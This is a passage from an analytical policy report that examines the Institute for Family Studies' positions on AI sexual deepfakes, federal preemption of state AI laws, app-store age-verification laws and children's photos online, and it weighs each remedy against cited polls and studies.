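None of the questions that IFS reported from the four surveys asked about deepfakes. The closest were two in September that listed "sexual exploitation" among the harms AI might do to children. One was the choice in the table. The other asked whether families should be able to sue an AI company whose products contributed to such harm, and 90% agreed. Respondents might have had nudify apps in mind, but IFS presented the survey as one about chatbots. The Washington Stand's *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters*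 (2026) put the December results under a headline about nudify apps, so readers could easily think the survey had asked about them.

The June and November polls show that far more voters opposed blocking state AI laws than supported it. Both questions were short and fairly neutral, and the gaps are much too wide to be sampling error. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* found something similar, with 59% against the ten-year moratorium and Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children and technology, so it has a stake in the issue, but its poll still gives IFS's results some support.

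But these opinions may be weakly held. Toscano and Bailey wrote that Americans were unaware of the moratorium when the House passed it, and about a quarter of voters in each poll were unsure. Neither question mentioned exceptions for criminal law or child safety, or a federal standard that would replace the state laws. The November question also combined two issues, since a voter could dislike attaching AI policy to a military bill without caring much about preemption.

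The "9-to-1" result is much weaker evidence of opposition to preemption. Respondents had to choose between protecting children from suicide and sparing tech companies a burden, with no middle option. Congress could pass national protections for children and override state laws in the same bill, and someone who wanted that would probably have chosen to protect children. The survey shows that people care more about children than about the growth of the AI industry, which few would have doubted. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), a November press release from the Institute for Family Studies, nonetheless lists the result as further proof of public opposition.

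IFS also overstates how much Republicans agree. In its summary of the November poll, it claims majorities "across parties", but only a plurality of Trump voters (43%) opposed the measure, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure.

In the December survey, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Republican-leaning voters nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who backed preemption. Those in strongly Republican states disliked a Republican who backed it, while those in Democratic states favored one. Toscano and Stone warn readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their votes.

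A later IFS survey of 1,000 Americans, in 2026, found that 82% favored having the White House vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it, according to The Daily Signal. The result has little bearing on preemption, because people can want federal testing whatever they think of state laws.

### From executive order to the FRONTIER Act

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise explored adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That effort also failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

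The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also called for White House officials to draft a national framework for Congress, with an exception for state child-safety laws.

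In early 2026, the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo opposing HB 286 as "unfixable". The Republican bill would have made the largest AI companies publish plans for reducing harm to children and the public. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), Toscano and Bailey wrote that the White House had promised to leave child-safety laws alone and appeared to have broken that promise.

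The complaint is fair politically but weaker as a reading of the order. The carve-out limits only what the framework may ask Congress to override, and doesn't restrict the task force, the funding condition or the White House's lobbying. HB 286 was also only partly about children, since it covered catastrophic risks too. Still, the episode shows that a promise to spare "child safety" laws offers little protection if the administration decides which bills qualify. A law against AI-made CSAM clearly would qualify, but one that lets adult women sue a nudify company probably wouldn't.

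The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April the task force joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI Act, a broad law on discrimination by automated systems. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The legislature replaced the law in May with a milder one, before any court had ruled on the suits. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. None of these federal actions was aimed at deepfake laws.

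Preemption proposals in Congress have narrowed. A draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety laws "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A state ban on building nudify tools might have been vulnerable to preemption because it regulates what developers may make.

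In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is much less sweeping. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws and rules for people who use AI, so state laws on sexual deepfakes would almost certainly stand.

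As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI rules in general. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. The danger of federal preemption that IFS warned of in June 2025 has receded, at least for deepfakes.

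### What IFS would accept

IFS does not oppose every form of preemption. In the April 2026 report, Hayden calls preemption a normal part of American government but objects to the broad versions that technology lobbyists have sought. He prefers the approach in Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Trahan now proposes something similar.

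Most of the report answers the White House's complaint that companies face a "patchwork" of state rules. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, including budget items and laws that set up study committees. Only 33 of them, passed in 12 states, put specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. He concludes that the states broadly agree about what they want from AI regulation.

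The low number is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. Two states can share a concern about deepfakes and still impose incompatible requirements on a company, and Hayden admits that the laws use different definitions. His finding is also in tension with IFS's argument of the previous June. If so few state laws regulate AI companies, a moratorium on regulating AI would have blocked fewer laws than IFS implied, unless courts read it very broadly.

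His deepfake figures also need careful reading. He reports 82 deepfake laws in 38 states, but the total includes 30 on political advertising and two on telemarketing. He lists 26 laws on AI-made CSAM and 29 on sexual deepfakes of adults, and a law can appear in more than one category. He also credits the Take It Down Act with making it a federal crime to publish AI-made CSAM, although older federal laws already covered it.

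In the report, Hayden comments on the Grok images, which IFS's other writing on deepfakes does not discuss. He writes that xAI produced about 23,000 images containing CSAM in 11 days, and he cites this as evidence that states were right to update their laws. Some of those images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

IFS also works on these issues through the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of nine groups that started in March 2026. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, chairs it, and the other members include NCOSE, the Heritage Foundation and the American Principles Project. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million that year campaigning for state and national laws to protect minors from AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026). Its targets include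 explicit material and chatbots that groom children or coach them in suicide. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put $100 million into an opposing political fund.

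## App stores, family photos and IFS's wider campaign against pornography

Grant Bailey proposes keeping nudify apps away from children and children's photos off the internet. Both remedies fit an older IFS campaign to shield minors from pornography and give parents more control over their children's phones.

### How an app-store accountability law works

App-store accountability laws mainly affect Apple and Google. After a store checks a user's age and asks a parent about a minor's download, it sends the app's developer an "age signal" containing the user's age band and whether a parent has consented, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* explains. In Texas, a parent must also approve in-app purchases.

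Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. Alabama became the fourth state in February 2026, when LexBlog (2026) was tracking bills in ten others. California has a modified version. Several of the laws' start dates have since changed, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026).

| State | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Texas | In force while lawsuits continue |
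| Alabama | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | Most of it takes effect May 6, 2027, and only private lawsuits can enforce it |
| Louisiana | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |

A federal judge blocked the Texas law on First Amendment grounds a week before its start date of January 1, 2026, according to Folks, in *Utah First State to Amend Its App Store Accountability Act*. The challengers were a student organization and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. In May an appeals court let Texas enforce the law during the appeal because it thought the state would probably win (Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). In July, Totenberg and Martin (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* that the Supreme Court had also let the law operate for now. That order does not settle whether the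 law is constitutional. Utah avoided a ruling by giving up the state's own power to enforce its law, and the trade group then dropped its case.

Senator Mike Lee's federal version, S. 1586, has made little progress. My Democracy's *Should App Stores Verify Users' Ages and Get Parental Consent for Minors?* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package of children's online safety measures, but the package lacks a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). That dispute could delay any federal law in this area.

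### Would it keep nudify apps from classmates?

In his essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Bailey writes that the App Store Accountability Act "would make it more difficult for children to be victimized by classmates". He doesn't explain how, but presumably a boy under 18 who wanted a nudify app would have to ask a parent, and few parents would agree.

That only works if the parent can tell what the app does. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photos, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both stores. The group, which investigates technology companies, tested most of them with AI-made pictures of women who do not exist. It counted apps that put a woman in a bikini as well as those that made her nude, so the total somewhat overstates the number of nudify apps in the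 strict sense. The apps had 705 million downloads, but many also offer ordinary photo and video editing, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people used them to make nudes.

The count supports Bailey's point that such apps get into the main stores, but the details weaken the case for his remedy. RemakeFace, for example, invited users to make funny memes with their friends' faces and carried an all-ages rating on Google Play. It also put a clothed woman's face on a topless body within seconds. A parent asked to approve RemakeFace would have had little reason to refuse. In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. It also found that both stores ran ads for nudify apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them.

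Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) provide better evidence on disguised apps in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They searched both stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps, and found 155 that let users combine two pictures of their own choosing. They then tried to put four AI-made faces onto nude bodies in each of those 155 apps, and all four swaps worked in 109 of them. Developers described none of the 155 as a nudify app, and more popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, so parents can't rely on an app's description or popularity to judge whether it is safe.

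The Texas rule on purchases might help more. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged for face swaps, at an average of about $5. A parent who had approved a free download would get a second chance to ask what the app was for, though a $5 charge for a photo app is unlikely to alarm them.

A more direct remedy is to make the apps refuse nude images. This is possible, since thirty of the apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested blocked all four swaps. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no equivalent rule. The failure rate was 59% on Google Play and 80% in Apple's store. The difference may have other causes, and 59% is still far too high. But a filter would work regardless of what the parent knew, and it would also stop adults, who could still download any app under an app-store accountability law.

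Outside pressure has had some effect too. Apple said it removed 28 apps after the January report, and Google removed 31. When the Tech Transparency Project tested RemakeFace again, the app no longer produced a topless image, although it still put women in bikinis.

The larger gap in Bailey's proposal is the web, because app stores do not control websites. A student whose parents won't allow an app can still use a nudify site in a browser. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite an estimate that nudify websites get more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* traced 4,431 ads on Meta's platforms to 13 websites and only six apps. Cost is not much of a barrier either, since a study by Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School found that 26 of 29 undressing services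 offered a free trial or free tier, according to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find or spread these images, including app stores, search engines, payment processors and web hosts. The map suggests where pressure might reach websites. One audit of 85 nudify sites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53.

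Minnesota's HF 1606, which became law in May 2026, bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an identifiable person. Mai and colleagues contrast it with laws in Texas and Tennessee that depend on what a developer intended or designed a tool to do. Minnesota's approach seems better suited to dealing with an app marketed as a way to make memes, because the developer's stated purpose doesn't matter. But foreign operators may ignore the law, and only three of the Android face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues studied had developers based in the United States.

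Bailey acknowledges that app-store laws would not solve the problem. He writes that the technology is already too widespread to contain, and that many of the forums where people develop it are beyond legislators' reach. An app-store law would probably stop some impulsive 13-year-olds, especially those whose phones also restrict web browsing. It would do much less to stop a determined student and nothing to stop a stranger abroad.

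### Keeping photos offline

Bailey expects the tools to remain available, so he proposes limiting the photos available to them. He argues that parents should not post pictures of their children on social media and that families should delete as many existing ones as they can. He also wants children to be unable to send photos, and he wants schools and youth groups to end photo-release waivers, which give them parents' permission to publish children's pictures. He calls this the "one sure, albeit difficult, line of defense".

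Keeping a child's photos offline doesn't guarantee protection, because a classmate can still take a picture in the cafeteria, save one from a group chat or photograph a page of the yearbook. Deleting 200 photos but missing one may do little to stop someone who knows the child. Bailey's more cautious claim, that a child without online photos is "much safer", is easier to defend, though he cites no study comparing such children with others.

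The advice makes most sense against strangers. A blackmailer needs a picture of a child's face and a way to contact the child, and a public social media account provides both. He would probably move on if he could find neither. Stopping children from sending pictures may matter even more, because most sextortion seems to involve real images. But for a teenager, that means a phone with no camera or no messaging, which is a much bigger demand than asking a parent to post less.

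Ending school waivers would also have drawbacks that Bailey doesn't discuss. Schools use pictures to report on teams, plays and prizes, and families who live far away like to see them. Schools could keep much of this benefit and make it harder for a stranger to connect a picture with a child by publishing fewer names alongside faces or putting photos behind a login. Bailey's proposal would also make the decision for everyone, whereas Ding and colleagues report that some schools in Australia and South Korea let students take their pictures out of the yearbook.

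The targets in school cases are mostly girls, so girls would also do most of the withdrawing from online life if families followed Bailey's advice. Ding and colleagues count women's retreat from online life, out of fear of such images, among the harms of sexual deepfakes. Williams warns that undressing services discourage women from taking part in public life. Families who follow Bailey's advice would accept some of that harm in advance. A 16-year-old who wants to publicize her music or get noticed by a college coach, for example, would give up a real opportunity.

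That doesn't make the advice wrong, and Bailey never blames a victim for having photos online. People lock their doors without thinking burglary is the homeowner's fault. A toddler's parent gives up very little by keeping an account private. But as a policy for teenagers, the advice puts most of the work of prevention on people who have done nothing wrong, and a school that adopted it might start asking a victim why her pictures were public.

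### The student who makes the image

Bailey says almost nothing about what should happen to a student who makes a fake nude. That is the main subject of *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a July brief for Stanford University by Riana Pfefferkorn (2025). She and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including police, platform staff, legislators and two victims, and obtained documents from four public school districts about incidents at five schools.

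Pfefferkorn concludes that most schools neither warn students about nudify apps nor train staff to respond. She says states should make clear whether teachers must report these incidents to the authorities, and should consider defining them as cyberbullying, since almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy. For students who make the images, she prefers counseling and education to criminal punishment, because children understand consequences less well than adults and the United States already locks up more of its young people than other countries do. Some sponsors of the new state laws admitted to the researchers that they hadn't really had child offenders in mind.

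Her approach addresses the classmate, whom Bailey's advice on photos can't stop. A boy who understands what a fake nude would do to a girl in his class may decide not to make one, however many pictures of her he can find. But there is little evidence that such teaching works. Pfefferkorn calls for research on whether it does, and mentions the risk that a lesson about nudify apps will lead some students to try them. Her interviewees disagreed about punishment, and some wanted prosecutions. The researchers found interviewees mainly through their own contacts and could not get interviews with school leaders.

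The two approaches are compatible, and one of Pfefferkorn's findings supports Bailey's case. Some interviewees thought that children might assume nudify apps are legal because app stores, search engines and social media ads offer them. Removing the apps from the stores would take away one reason to think so. But a survey Pfefferkorn cites suggests that children often know the law, since a large majority of minors recognized that making deepfake nudes of other children is illegal.

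### IFS's campaign for age verification

IFS's work on technology goes back to 2019. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, a 2025 IFS interview, Toscano says this work took shape after several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia, said their children's addiction to electronics was the biggest threat to their families. IFS then joined a coalition that wrote model laws for states. Some would make pornography sites verify that visitors are adults, and others cover app stores, smart devices and social media. Toscano says IFS contributed to several dozen laws, but does not separate its contribution from its allies'.

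Toscano blames the courts for the lack of such rules in earlier decades, especially the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling in *Reno v. ACLU*, which he misdates to 1998. The ruling struck down federal limits on indecent material online because they restricted too much speech between adults. But in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law, HB 1181, that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. Brad Wilcox, who founded IFS, had joined the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt and other scholars in filing a brief supporting Texas. Toscano called the decision "a total vindication" and named a federal age-verification law, Senator Lee's SCREEN Act, as a next step.

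Age verification does little about sexual deepfakes. It can stop a 15-year-old from seeing one on a pornography site, but adults can still watch it, and the woman it depicts gains no right to have it removed. The fakes of Elliston Berry spread among her classmates, so an age check on pornography sites would not have helped her. Age checks are more useful on nudify websites, which app-store laws don't cover, and *Paxton* probably makes Texas's existing age-check law for such sites easier to defend. But these checks verify only the user's age, so an adult can still make a fake without the consent of the person in the photo.

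### Objections to age checks

Civil-liberties groups object that age checks make everyone hand over sensitive information to restrict children. An adult who proves his age to a pornography site may leave a record of what he watches, and a leak could ruin him. Some adults will stay away from lawful material for that reason. Supporters reply that shops have long asked for proof of age before selling adult magazines, and that a well-designed system can confirm that someone is over 18 without keeping his name. The quality of the system matters a great deal, because a website could store a copy of a driver's license, while a shop assistant who glances at one does not.

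App-store laws avoid part of this problem. The store checks a user's age once and tells developers only the age band, so fewer companies handle identity documents, and the check doesn't reveal anyone's sexual interests. But the check applies to every account holder, including people who only want a weather app. Utah's amended law extends it to existing accounts as well as new ones.

App-store laws also raise a harder free-speech question than *Paxton* did. That case concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, while app-store laws require parental consent for most apps, including news, religious and political apps that minors have a right to read. According to ComplianceHub's *The New Era of Digital Gatekeeping*, the federal judge who first blocked the Texas law concluded that it restricted speech based on content and was not the least restrictive way to protect children. Supporters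 answer that the decision belongs to parents and that the state itself forbids no app. That answer is reasonable for most families, but it does little for a teenager whose parent refuses every app.

Just for stopping fake nudes, a filter on nude images seems a better tradeoff. It wouldn't require anyone to identify themselves, and it wouldn't affect news apps.

### Consent or pornography

IFS, the Heritage Foundation and other think tanks backed "A Future for the Family", a declaration published in January 2025 with 28 signatories. It sets out ten principles for technology. One is to protect human sexuality from pornography, child sexual abuse material and other AI-generated sexual content, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*. Others promote natural fertility methods and respect for "the natural cycle of mortality".

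Two months later, Toscano and Hayden (2025), in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sent the White House five recommendations for its AI plan. The first four concern a presidential council on technology and the family, family impact assessments, AI research and job losses. The fifth, protecting minors from AI, covers deepfake CSAM, plagiarism and chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners. They ask the government to monitor AI-related crime and protect minors from AI-made CSAM, but propose no specific deepfake law. They are much more definite that AI sexual or romantic companions "should not be permitted to come to market in the United States", a ban that would apply to adults too. Part of their reasoning is that people who expect AI to replace real relationships may be less likely to marry and have children.

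An adult who talks to an invented AI girlfriend has not taken anyone's likeness, so IFS's position can't rest on consent alone. One reason to oppose a sexual deepfake is that the person in it did not consent. Another is that pornography itself harms viewers, marriages and children, whoever appears in it. Toscano gave both reasons when he endorsed the Take It Down Act, objecting to the theft of a child's face and to classmates feeding a porn addiction. Mary Szoch of the Family Research Council, an ally of IFS, made the second argument more directly, telling The Washington Stand that nudify apps would ruin the lives of viewers as well as victims.

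The two reasons lead to the same answer in the cases that most worry parents, and to different answers elsewhere.

| Case | Objection based on consent | Objection based on pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude of a classmate | Yes | Yes |
| AI sexual companion made from a real woman's photo without her agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Humiliating fake of a real woman in a bikini | Yes | Only if it counts as pornography |
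| AI sexual video of a performer who licensed her likeness | No | Yes |
| AI sexual image of an adult who does not exist | No | Yes |

This explains how IFS and the National Organization for Women could support the same bill. Both reasons justify removing a fake nude within 48 hours, punishing the person who published it and banning the app that made it, but they lead to different views on whether adults should be free to make sexual images of invented people. IFS does not appear to have proposed a law against such images, but the principles it sponsored in January 2025 are plainly against them.

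The usual name for these images is in dispute. Bailey uses "deepfake pornography" throughout his essay. Ding and colleagues note that activists object to that phrase because "pornography" wrongly suggests that the person consented. Some feminist critics object to more than the lack of consent. Williams argues that undressing services turn women into objects for men's pleasure, which is close to one part of the conservative case against pornography, although she draws different conclusions about the family.

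American law on sexual images of adults mostly follows the consent argument. The Take It Down Act and most state laws apply only to images of identifiable people. Sexual images of invented adults are generally protected speech unless they are obscene, which depends on community standards, whether the material is patently offensive and whether it has serious value. A ban on all AI pornography would therefore be much harder to defend in court than a ban on sexual deepfakes of real people.

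Sexual images of invented children are a difficult case for anyone who relies on consent, because they depict no identifiable child. The models that produce such images have commonly trained on pictures of actual abuse, as Pfefferkorn notes, so real victims may still be involved. The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling nonetheless protects wholly synthetic images that are not obscene, and Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on obscene ones. People who care mainly about consent and people who oppose all pornography usually want the same prohibition here, but the first group needs a reason beyond consent.
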